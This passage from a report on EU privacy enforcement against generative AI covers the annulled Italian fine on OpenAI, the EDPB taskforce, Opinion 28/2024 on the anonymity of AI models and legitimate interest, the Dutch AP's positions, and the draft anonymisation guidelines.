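The Garante kept its case. It had formally started enforcement proceedings in January 2024, twenty days before Ireland took the lead, and on 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground and had not properly informed users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also objected to the unreported data breach and the lack of age checks, and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

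A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* that the court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The court relied on an Article 64 opinion that the Board had adopted in July 2019. Under that opinion, if a company sets up a main establishment in another member state during a case, the authority must transfer the case there unless it has already adopted a final decision.

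The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, and that OpenAI's had ended before Ireland took the lead. A footnote in the taskforce's report had also mentioned transfers for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The court rejected the distinction because it would require judges to examine the merits of a case to determine who could investigate it. The taskforce had helped the authorities agree on what to ask OpenAI, but they had not settled which of them could still decide the case.

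The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

### The wider taskforce of February 2025

While the Italian case was in court, DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, prompted the Board to give the taskforce the broader role it had refused a year earlier. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data, and other authorities were also looking into the chatbot.

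The members discussed this on 11 February. According to the minutes, the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), they thought the taskforce should cover AI enforcement in general and coordinate the work on DeepSeek. They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters, without limiting any authority's power to act. Italy could still issue an emergency order alone, but the others would have a faster way to respond together.

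The AP attended, but its position is unknown.

### The criticism that little enforcement followed

After the Rome judgment, an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum summed up the result as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". No other European authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. According to the article, a representative of one authority said shortly after the Italian fine that its own decision was ready and would be published very soon, but it never appeared. Meanwhile, the authorities kept publishing guidance on scraping and training.

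But the same article also describes changes that companies made after regulators stepped in. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In June 2024 the DPC got Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

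These changes are real, but they are weak evidence that the taskforce was effective. The Garante obtained the first ones through a ban it had imposed before the taskforce existed, and the DPC obtained the others as lead authority for Meta and X. The article also credits the investigations and the taskforce with helping to push OpenAI to set up in Europe. But OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the Italian ban and the taskforce. The Garante later lost its case because the DPC had recognised that subsidiary.

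The Board's Chair, Anu Talus, defended the approach when the members widened the taskforce. She called the GDPR "a legal framework that promotes responsible innovation" and said the taskforce and the quick response team would coordinate and support the authorities, as quoted in National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Statement on Age Assurance* (2025). Her defence responds better to critics who think the GDPR holds back AI than to critics who want more fines. A stronger response to those who want fines is that the taskforce never had the power to impose them.

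In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International told the AP's new chair that the time for raising awareness was over, because organisations knew their duties and refused to change. They cited police databases and government profiling rather than chatbots.

Enforcement against OpenAI under the one-stop shop now depends mainly on the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which critics have long accused of being slow with large technology companies. The DPC does open formal AI cases, such as the large-scale inquiry into X that it began in February 2026 after reports that users could prompt Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The Rome court did not address whether the DPC would take up the Italian findings on OpenAI.

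The AP could still influence a DPC decision on OpenAI by objecting to it, but only once the DPC submits a draft. According to PPC Land, the AP was among eleven authorities that objected to the DPC's draft decision on WhatsApp's transparency. The Board then required a much higher fine than the DPC had proposed, and in 2021 WhatsApp had to pay €225 million.

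## Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and the Dutch view of legitimate interest

Ireland's DPC asked the Board for an Article 64(2) opinion on AI models on 4 September 2024. Data protection authorities would have to take the opinion into account, unlike the taskforce's report on ChatGPT. The DPC pointed out that the authorities had no common position. In July, for example, Hamburg's authority had argued that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, do not store personal data, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues. On that view, people's rights to see, correct or erase their data would not apply to the model itself.

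The Chair and the DPC agreed on 13 September that the file was complete. The Chair then extended the Board's deadline to 20 December because the subject was complex. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December.

The DPC had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interest before and after training, and what happens to a model if its training was unlawful. The EDPB (2024) answered these questions but did not analyse several related ones, most importantly the use of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and political opinions, which the GDPR prohibits companies from using unless an exception applies. On these, the Board only cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that ruling, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition if the company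 cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest when it collects the data.

### When a model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A trained model contains parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, rather than records about people. But the Board wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that someone may be able to extract it. It therefore concluded that trained models are not always anonymous. Models designed to reproduce personal data never are, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice.

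Other models have to pass two tests. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data from its answers, on purpose or by accident. Both tests apply to every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough.

An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information they could obtain. "Anyone else" includes people who were not meant to have access to the model. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more attempts at identification than a model that only a company's own staff can use.

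The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board listed what an authority may look at, though no item on the list is decisive:

- **Design:** which sources the developer chose, what personal data it removed before training, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that one person's data hardly affects the result.
- **Checks on the design:** audits and code reviews that show whether the developer built the model as planned.
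- **Attack tests:** attempts to find out whether a person's data was in the training set (membership inference), or to reconstruct the training data from the model (model inversion).
- **Documentation:** who tested the model, when, how and with what results, and how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters.

Passing a test only shows that the model resists that attack. A filter on answers may stop the model from repeating someone's address, but it does not help against a person who has the model's parameters. If the evidence does not convince the authority, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB's secretariat summed up the standard for anonymity as "the bar is high" in slides for a 2025 webinar.

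### The test for legitimate interest

A developer needs a legal ground for training a model on personal data, even if the finished model is anonymous. The Board confirmed that legitimate interest can be the ground for both training and using a model, and set out how an authority should check each of the three conditions for relying on it.

The company first has to name an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real, not speculative. This is usually easier than the other steps. The Board gave the examples of offering a conversational assistant and detecting fraud.

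The company then has to show that it needs the personal data. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose just as well, using personal data is unnecessary. A developer that could manage with less personal data also has to explain why it took more.

Finally, the authority weighs the company's interest against those of the people concerned. Scraping counts heavily against the company because it is indiscriminate and affects very many people, some of whom may censor themselves online if they feel watched. The authority also considers benefits, such as a model giving people better access to healthcare or education.

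Much of this balance depends on what people can reasonably expect. A customer who types a question into a company's chatbot has a direct relationship with the company and may know that the chatbot adapts its answers to them. Someone who wrote on a forum ten years ago has no such relationship and may not know that the post is still online. The Board told authorities to consider the source of the data, the source's privacy settings and whether people made the data public themselves. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect it.

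A company can strengthen its case with safeguards that the GDPR does not already require. It could replace names with invented ones, wait between collecting the data and training so that people have time to object, or let anyone opt out without giving a reason. When scraping, it could leave out sensitive websites and those whose owners refuse scraping in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Jameson and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird thought the ChatGPT taskforce had implied that social media must not be scraped, and noted with approval that the Board no longer did so.

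### A Dutch company with an unlawfully trained model

The DPC's last question was whether unlawful training also makes the later use of a model unlawful. For example, a company in Utrecht might run a chatbot that answers tenants' questions for housing associations, using a model trained on forum posts that someone scraped without a legal ground.

If the Utrecht company scraped the data and trained the model itself, and the model still contains personal data, the AP could order the company to delete that data. The company could then no longer use the data in the chatbot. Without such an order, the AP would have to decide whether training the model and running the chatbot serve separate purposes, and how far the missing legal ground affects the chatbot. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the unlawful scraping weighs against the company in the balancing test.

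If the company got the model from another developer, it is responsible for its own use but has to check how the developer obtained the training data. It should find out where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people whose data was used, the more thorough this check has to be. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that those systems comply with data protection law, but the AP would not have to accept that declaration as proof.

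If the developer made the model anonymous before the company started using it, the GDPR does not apply to the model, and the unlawful scraping does not affect the chatbot. But tenants will type in their names and perhaps their rent arrears. The GDPR applies to those messages, and the company needs a legal ground for using them.

In all these cases, an authority can still act against whoever trained the model unlawfully. It can fine the developer or order the deletion of part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, as long as that is proportionate. The Board suggested considering whether the developer could repair the damage by retraining.

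The rule on anonymous models gives developers a good reason to remove personal data. It also lets a company keep earning money from a model whose training broke the law, unless the authority responsible for overseeing the training intervenes.

### The vote of 17 December 2024

The members met remotely and declared the discussion confidential, but the EDPB's public minutes, *100th Plenary meeting* (2025), describe the main points. Talus said the opinion would send "a positive and constructive message on AI matters". The members added an opening statement on the benefits of AI and a passage on using personal data to avoid bias. Some staff from the expert subgroups thought the list of factors for reasonable expectations was long enough, while others wanted more practical examples. The members amended that text and the passage on companies that use a model they trained unlawfully.

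In the final vote, 26 EU members were in favour, one was against and one abstained. The authorities of Iceland and Norway, which are outside the EU, also supported the opinion.

The AP attended, but its vote is not public. Wolfsen was no longer Deputy Chair by then.

### The AP's strict reading and the tennis association

While the Board was working on the opinion, the AP lost a long dispute about the first condition of legitimate interest. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the AP had excluded purely commercial interests in its 2019 guidance. A company that wanted to use personal data only to make money would have needed another legal ground, such as consent.

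The test case concerned the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, which sold members' data to two sponsors in 2018, according to the EU Court of Justice's (CJEU) judgment in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024). A sports shop received names and addresses for a leaflet with special offers. The largest Dutch provider of games of chance also received dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign. After some members complained, the AP fined the association €525,000 on 20 December 2019.

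The association admitted that it had not asked for consent, but said it had a legitimate interest in strengthening its ties with members and offering them discounts. The AP replied that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it as worthy of protection, which it called a "positive criterion". The association argued for a "negative criterion", under which any interest qualifies unless it is contrary to the law. In 2022 the Amsterdam court asked the Court of Justice which criterion was correct.

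The AP's position had some support in earlier case law, which requires a restrictive reading of every legal ground other than consent. But the GDPR's introduction lists direct marketing, which is usually commercial, as a possible legitimate interest.

The AP had faced criticism for years over its reading of legitimate interest. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission objected to the reading in 2020, and a court ruled against the AP in 2022. FEDMA (2022), which represents the marketing industry, called the reading "over-restrictive" and said that a case about the video platform VoetbalTV had already weakened it. Marketers stood to gain from a looser rule, so the Commission's criticism carries more weight.

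On 4 October 2024 the Court rejected the AP's criterion. Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024) explains that an interest does not have to appear in a law to be legitimate, and that even a purely commercial one can qualify. According to Li's *Latest Updates on The Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing Personal Data* (2024), the ruling pleased businesses across the EU. But it did not make the sale of members' data lawful, because a company still has to meet the other two conditions. The decision on the fine was up to the Amsterdam court.

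The ruling also mattered for AI because, under the AP's criterion, a developer that scraped the web to build a commercial chatbot could have failed the first condition, whatever safeguards it used. The Board cited the ruling in Opinion 28/2024 and focused mostly on necessity and the balance of interests. The dispute has had a lasting effect on Wolfsen's reputation. In *New chair of the Netherlands’ DPA* (2026), the Dutch lawyers Meijer and Brand wrote that his "ultra-strict interpretation" had caused major controversies.

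### The AP's consultation paper on generative AI

In its May 2025 consultation paper, *Moving forward responsibly*, the AP explained how it would apply the opinion. The paper covers foundation models, which are large general models on which other companies build their own applications. The AP now wrote that legitimate interest seemed to be the only possible ground for scraping data to train them. A developer has a better chance of meeting the conditions if it collects data selectively and anonymises it before training.

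The AP still thought the vast majority of generative AI models did not comply with the law. Developers had scraped almost everything public on the internet, which very probably included special categories of data that people had not published themselves. Such data made up only a small part of the total, but in the AP's view that did not make collecting it lawful.

The paper follows the Board's scenarios for a developer and a company that uses the developer's model, but adds a rule on special categories of personal data, which the Board's opinion had left out. If the model is not demonstrably anonymous and the company finds that the training data included special categories, the company may not use the model.

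This is awkward for the company in Utrecht. The AP told companies that using foundation models is not inherently unlawful, but that most of these models probably contain data that would rule out their use. A company that checks its model carefully is therefore more likely to have to stop using it than one that checks carelessly.

The AP considered whether AI developers could benefit from the more lenient rule for search engines, which have to assess special categories of personal data only after someone asks for removal. It saw similarities, since search engines and AI developers both collect as much data as they can. But one person's data cannot yet be reliably removed from a trained model the way a result can be removed from a search engine. The AP did not rule out that the Court might extend the rule to AI, but for now it told developers to check for special categories of data before scraping.

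To protect people's rights, the AP suggested that developers let people search the training data, and that they quickly replace old models with new ones trained without the data people had asked them to erase. A company that only uses a model can do neither, so it needs a contract that requires the developer to help. The AP wrote that supplying a foundation model without such an agreement cannot be lawful.

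The paper is less convincing on invented statements. At one point the AP treats them as "not personal data" because they do not come from the training set, although a false claim about a named person can harm them whatever its source. Yet the AP also requires companies to prevent incorrect personal data in a model's answers, and the Board had written that data extracted from a model can be personal even if inaccurate.

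The AP also cited the December opinion as an example of the standards and opinions it was "actively writing". This suggests that the AP helped draft the opinion, but the paper does not identify any passage as the AP's. The AP invited comments until 27 June 2025 and planned to publish a final version later that year. It is unclear whether it has.

### Criticism of the opinion

The digital rights network EDRi and lawyers for businesses both found the opinion too open, for different reasons. In EDRi's *The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* (2025), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal compared the opinion to an inkblot in which everyone sees what they want to see. She criticised the short timetable and the limited and uneven involvement of outside groups. She also thought the focus on legitimate interest would let companies train on people's data without asking them.

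The GDPR's deadline largely set the timetable, even with the extension, but the Board held an event for interested parties and consulted the Commission's AI Office. It focused on legitimate interest because the DPC had asked about it, though it could have said more about when consent would be the better ground.

Jameson and colleagues counted "case by case" 16 times in the opinion, and "may" or "might" 161 times. They expected national authorities to reach different conclusions, which would defeat the purpose of asking for an opinion. They found the French authority's guidance on legitimate interest more complete, and said the opinion lacked an answer on special categories of data and on the case law about search engines. They suspected that some of the vagueness was deliberate, because the technology and the law were changing fast.

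The Board gave similar reasons in its press release: the request was broad, and AI models vary enormously and develop quickly. It also wrote in the opinion that national authorities are responsible for judging specific models. That is a fair reason not to approve or prohibit whole types of models, but it does not explain why the Board gave so few worked examples. The DPC, which had asked for the opinion, welcomed it as a source of clarity for the industry, according to the IAPP.

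Parts of the opinion are specific. A developer can no longer claim that its model is anonymous simply because it is a language model, and has to document any claim of anonymity.

### Anonymisation guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

The Board has since begun to fill some of the gaps. Opinion 28/2024 still relied on guidance from 2014 for its tests of anonymity. On 7 July 2026 the Board adopted a draft replacement, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026), so the text may still change.

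Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If any of these is possible, the data may still be anonymous, but establishing that requires further analysis.

The main change, which follows a ruling by the Court of Justice, is that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each can do with it. For instance, a hospital may be able to identify patients in a dataset, while an independent research institute that receives extracts cannot. A company that does not want to assess each organisation separately can use a simpler, stricter method that ignores these differences.

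For AI, this could mean that a model is anonymous for the company in Utrecht but not for its developer, which still has the training data. This reasoning would help less with models that anyone can download. The Board points to a case about a press release, where the Court considered the research skills of investigative journalists because they were among the intended readers. A public model would similarly have to be anonymous even to its most capable likely users.

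Jameson and colleagues had asked how an attack on a model could count as a means reasonably likely to be used, given that case law refers to legal means. The EDPB's members discussed illegal means in June 2026 and, according to its minutes, agreed to add practical examples. Some argued that a wrong identification may still count as an identification if someone acts on it against the person. The Board has also issued guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to the Maltese authority, the IDPC, they cover the legal ground and the conditions for using special categories of personal data.

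Lawmakers may change the rules before these guidelines have had much effect. The Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal from November 2025 that is separate from the amendments to the AI Act, would add a clause to the GDPR stating that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. The Board already accepts this in principle, so the clause would confirm much of Opinion 28/2024, but it would also make this legal basis harder to challenge.

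The Board is more worried about another part of the proposal, which would change the definition of personal data. In June 2026 Talus told the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, that it was crucial not to adopt that change because it could seriously weaken data protection. McGrath replied that the change only codified the Court's case law. A narrower definition could also make it easier for developers to claim their models are anonymous. That June, the proposal was with the European Parliament and the Council, and it is unclear how far they have got since.
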